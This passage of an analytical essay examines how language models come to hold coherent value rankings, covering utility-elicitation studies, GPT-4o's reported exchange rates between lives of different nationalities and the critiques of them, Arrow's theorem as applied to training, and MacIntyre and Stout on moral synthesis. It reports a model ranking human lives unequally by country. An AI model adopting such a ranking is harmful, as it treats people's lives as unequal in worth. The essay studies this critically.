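The first two rows average results over four habits, while the DeepSeek row comes from one habit and one training run. Both methods made the models less decisive, but grafting reduced decisiveness less in every case. In OLMo 3, a model family with checkpoints available from each stage of training, changes preserved coherence only if the researchers made them before post-training began.

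Nutter and colleagues suggest that direct training of the assistant interferes with the post-training that made it coherent. This would explain why the same documents do more harm after post-training than before it. However, they compare altered assistants with one another, which doesn't show how coherent the base model was. Training an assistant on long documents may also damage its ability to follow a question at all, which would make its preferences less decisive wherever they came from.

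Even if post-training makes preferences coherent, it may not determine what those preferences are. It may only make the model answer as one character, whose views still come mostly from the corpus. Researchers could test this directly by eliciting utilities from different developers' base models, using example questions and answers because base models don't reliably follow instructions. If the models' utilities already agreed on contested policies, the corpus would be the likely cause. If they agreed only after post-training, the likely cause would be the developers' similar aims.

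Mazeika and colleagues have shown that further training can change a model's ranking of options considerably. They used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to choose each option about as often as the assembly did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and it moved away from the cluster of other models on the political map. The new ranking predicted its answers to open-ended questions nearly as well as the old one had. The share of these questions on which it named its highest-ranked option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

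The experiment shows that a corpus doesn't permanently fix a model's ranking, but a ranking can be easy to change without being accidental. The evidence makes it unlikely that the shared ranking is an accident of individual training runs. It is still unclear whether the ranking depends on choices that the whole industry happened to make in post-training.

### Rankings that people hold

Gemma 4 31B is the best example of a model whose ranking people appear to hold. Its single ordering of the Moral Machine characters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the largest human ordering. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the 1,225 pairs are in the same order and the other quarter, about 310, are reversed.

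The human ordering may not be the view of any particular group, either. It is a statistical component that explains a share of answers, not a share of people. The same person could protect children in one dilemma and doctors in the next, and so contribute to two components. To show that a group endorses Gemma's ranking, researchers would need to find people who hold it across many dilemmas, and preferably who still accept it when they see it written out.

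Gemma 3 12B looks more like an unendorsed case, since its components match neither of the two main human orderings. Chawla and colleagues describe the difference between the two models as a success of alignment in the newer, larger one. On that view, greater capability brings a model's ranking closer to one that people hold. Someone who thinks the unification is arbitrary would expect the opposite.

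The rates at which GPT-4o appeared to exchange lives seem to point in the other direction. Mazeika and colleagues report that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they asked about saving different numbers of people from terminal illness in different countries, obtained a utility for each outcome, and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

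where N is the number of people saved. Because ln(1) is 0, one Japanese life has a utility of b_Japan. In a simplified version of their calculation, the number of American lives with the same utility is

N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a_US ).

This number is sensitive to small changes in the utilities. If a_US is 0.5 and the gap between the two values of b is 1.15, N is about 10. If the gap is half as large, N is about 3.2.

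GPT-4o put Nigeria first, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hardly anyone would defend this as a ranking of human worth. People who favour some nationalities usually favour their own, and most moral traditions that discuss the matter today claim to value everyone equally.

But the list is close to the order of average income, from poorest to richest. Many people believe that those who are worse off should come first, and GPT-4o may have applied this belief to a question where it doesn't belong. If so, a model can learn a common belief from its sources and still reach a conclusion that almost none of the people who hold that belief would accept.

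Olli Järviniemi objected that the exchange rates don't mean what they appear to mean. The claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life suggests that it might advise an army to sacrifice nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person, multiply the value of Japanese lives by ten when comparing charities, or, if it ran a company, tolerate ten times as great a risk of death for American workers as for Japanese workers. Researchers could test each of these by putting the model in a simulated situation and varying the nationalities. The study didn't run such tests, and Järviniemi thinks it provides very little evidence about how they would turn out.

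It is reasonable to worry about a stated preference even if nobody acts on it. If a man says he values foreigners less, we don't wait for him to harm one before objecting. But applying this reasoning to a model assumes that the model understood the question as a comparison of lives.

The prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, but does not specify that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and prefer the more surprising one. Another critic of the study reran the test on GPT-4o with wording that specified that anyone not saved would die. The rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording to about 1.7 with the new wording. The rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed in the same order, so the preference remained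 but was much weaker.

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models and found only one that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. The imbalance therefore appears in models other than GPT-4o, but the similar method raises the same doubts about interpretation. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

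The size of the rate matters to the charge that nobody endorses the ranking. A rate of ten would put GPT-4o outside nearly every moral tradition in its corpus. But a rate of 1.7 is closer to equal worth, which many traditions accept, and not far from the modest priority for the poor that some people defend. Researchers can't tell whether anyone holds the model's ranking until they know which wording reveals it.

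The simulated citizen assembly was meant to be representative, but language models stood in for the citizens, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Real citizens might vote differently, and might reject the result after seeing it, so a model that follows the assembly's preferences is not guaranteed their endorsement.

### Shared habits and reasons

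A ranking can be widespread among people and still lack a good reason. For example, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better. Under one such curve, money delayed by t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value.

People tend to discount the future in the same way, and it leads them to reverse their decisions. Suppose k is 0.2. Someone choosing between $1,000 now and $1,100 in a month will take the $1,000, because the later sum is worth only about $917 to them. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,100 is worth about $306 and the $1,000 about $294, so they prefer to wait. A year later, they will change their minds and take the $1,000. Capable models share this pattern with people, so it is hardly an accident,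 but few people would defend it as a principle.

Much of a typical model's ranking has reasons behind it. Almost every moral outlook in the corpus includes reasons to prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact. The charge that the ranking lacks reasons is plausible only where these outlooks conflict, such as on how much liberty to give up for equality.

The form of a utility function already favors one side in some of these conflicts. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that it can represent an absolute moral prohibition only by giving some outcomes infinite values. Suppose a libertarian believes that nobody may restrict a physician's freedom of contract, however many patients would benefit. If a model trades this freedom against equality at a steady rate, its preferences conflict with that belief, even if it gives freedom a very high value. The rate can't be a neutral compromise, because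 the libertarian rejects any such trade.

### Training as a vote

Perhaps the model's ranking is justified as a fair summary of what its sources prefer. Chawla and colleagues liken a model to a "parliament of thoughts". Millions of writers with incompatible values contribute to pretraining, many judges contribute to post-training, and each answer reflects their combined influence. If training is like a vote, voting theory can help show whether a fair summary is possible.

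The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, in one important sense, it is not. His theorem concerns rules that take the complete and transitive rankings of two or more voters, covering at least three options, and turn them into a single complete and transitive ranking. He set out four conditions that a reasonable rule would seem to meet:

- The rule produces a ranking whatever combination of rankings the voters have.
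- If every voter prefers x to y, the result also puts x above y.
- The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- No single voter's preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others think.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the last three, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the third condition.

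To see how, suppose five writers rank the three school systems. Each gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, a method called the Borda count. Three writers put abolishing private schools first, the mixed system second and the all-private system third. The other two put the mixed system first, the all-private system second and abolition third. Abolition gets 6 points, the mixed system 7 and the all-private system 2, so the mixed system wins.

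Now suppose the two writers in the minority move the all-private system to the bottom of their lists. They still prefer the mixed system to abolition. But abolition rises to 8 points while the mixed system stays at 7, so abolition wins. The order of these two systems has changed, although no writer has changed how they rank one against the other.

Post-training can work in much this way. In the common method that learns from comparisons between answers, a statistical model gives each answer a score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. If θ(x) is the score of answer x, the best fit makes the predicted wins of each answer equal its observed wins:

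Σ_y σ(θ(x) − θ(y)) = Σ_y P(x over y),

where both sums run over all the other answers. If every pair appears equally often, an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The scores therefore rank the answers by total wins, which is exactly the order that a Borda count would give. In practice some pairs appear more often than others, so the order can also depend on which comparisons the developer happens to collect.

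So if training resembles a vote, a consistent ranking has a drawback. It may follow one outlook on every question, or how the model ranks equality against liberty may depend on what its sources think about some third value. The model could prefer one option when most writers prefer another, even if the developer did nothing unfair.

However, the likeness fails in several ways. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but a developer has only one corpus. Many real disagreements are orderly enough to avoid the problem. Suppose we arrange the school systems from most public to most private, and every writer has a favourite and likes the other systems less the further they are from it on this scale. With an odd number of writers, majority voting then always gives a transitive ranking and meets Arrow's other three conditions. The single left–right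 direction on the political map suggests that many policy disputes have roughly this structure, although an analysis of simulated politicians may exaggerate it.

Arrow's theorem also requires the combined ranking to be complete and transitive, which rules out cycles. Models do produce some cycles, and a voting rule that allows a few can meet all the other conditions. The theorem also assumes that voters give only the order of their preferences. Writers convey how strongly they feel as well, and the theorem does not apply to a rule that can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

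The most important difference between a vote and a body of writing is that writers give reasons, while a vote only counts each side's supporters. A model that has learned those reasons might detect that one side relies on a factual mistake, or that the two sides want compatible things. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model's ranking is unreasoned, but it does undermine one defence of the ranking, that a large and careful enough count of opinions would justify it.

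### MacIntyre's test and Stout's reply

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), a successor to *After Virtue*, MacIntyre describes what a justified synthesis would need. He thinks a tradition of moral thought has its own problems and its own standards for judging solutions. It sometimes falls into crisis, which means it stops making progress by those standards. A new theory resolves the crisis if it solves the problems that had defeated the tradition, explains why the tradition could not solve them, and keeps enough of its central beliefs to count as a continuation of it. A synthesis of two traditions has to do this for both.

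MacIntyre's main example is Thomas Aquinas, who in the thirteenth century inherited both the Christian theology of Augustine and the newly recovered philosophy of Aristotle. Each seemed complete, and they conflicted on important points. Aristotle held that human life aims at happiness, but Aquinas, as MacIntyre reads him, argues that no happiness available in this life fully meets Aristotle's own description of it. An Aristotelian can recognise this gap, and Aquinas turns to theology to fill it. In return, Aristotle gave Augustine's followers an account of nature and human knowledge that their own tradition lacked. Aquinas tried to show each side that it had reasons of its own to accept the result, rather than averaging the two views or counting their supporters.

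A synthesis of the two arguments about private medicine would have to do something similar. Its proponent might tell the defender of freedom that a person who couldn't get treatment as a child has little real freedom to make contracts as an adult, so some public provision follows from the value of freedom itself. The proponent might also tell the defender of equality that banning private practice creates a new kind of inequality by leaving patients dependent on officials. Neither argument clearly succeeds, but each starts from a premise its audience already accepts.

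A ranking can't pass or fail this test because it contains no arguments, but a model's explanation could. Current models can write an essay that attempts such a synthesis, though their explanations often depend on the verdict they have just given. Researchers would therefore need to show that people on each side judge, by their own standards, that the synthesis solves a problem of theirs, and that the model's choices in new cases follow from it.

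In *Ethics after Babel* (1988), the philosopher Jeffrey Stout argues that MacIntyre asks for too much, because people have always put moral languages together from whatever was available. He calls this moral bricolage, after the French word for odd jobs done with the materials at hand. Thinkers assess their problems, take apart the ideas they have inherited, discard some pieces, and rearrange and add to the rest. Aquinas did this with pieces of Aristotle, Augustine, the Stoics and scripture. If Aquinas's work is MacIntyre's model of a sound synthesis, modern moral language can't be faulty just because it is made of fragments.

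Stout also thinks that MacIntyre exaggerates how much people disagree. We notice disputes about abortion or private medicine because we agree about so much else, such as that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong. On this view, a model that combines concepts from many traditions is doing what every competent moral speaker does, and its ranking doesn't need to rest on a single theory.

MacIntyre could reply that Aquinas not only selected useful pieces but showed how they belonged together. Stout doesn't approve of every combination either. A bricoleur chooses pieces to solve a problem and can replace one that doesn't work. Pretraining keeps whatever helps predict the next word, and post-training keeps whatever judges prefer. Either process may preserve a good moral idea, since good ideas are often common and popular, but not because the idea solves a moral problem.

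Stout's standard is easier to meet than MacIntyre's, and easier to test. A model would have to state what each side loses under a particular policy on private medicine, recognise when a new case shows that its usual trade-off works badly, and change the trade-off for that reason in similar cases. It would not have to reconcile equality and liberty in general. Retraining on a simulated assembly doesn't test whether a model meets Stout's standard, because the researchers supplied the new preferences. A better experiment would give the model only the objection to its usual trade-off and check which of its later choices changed.
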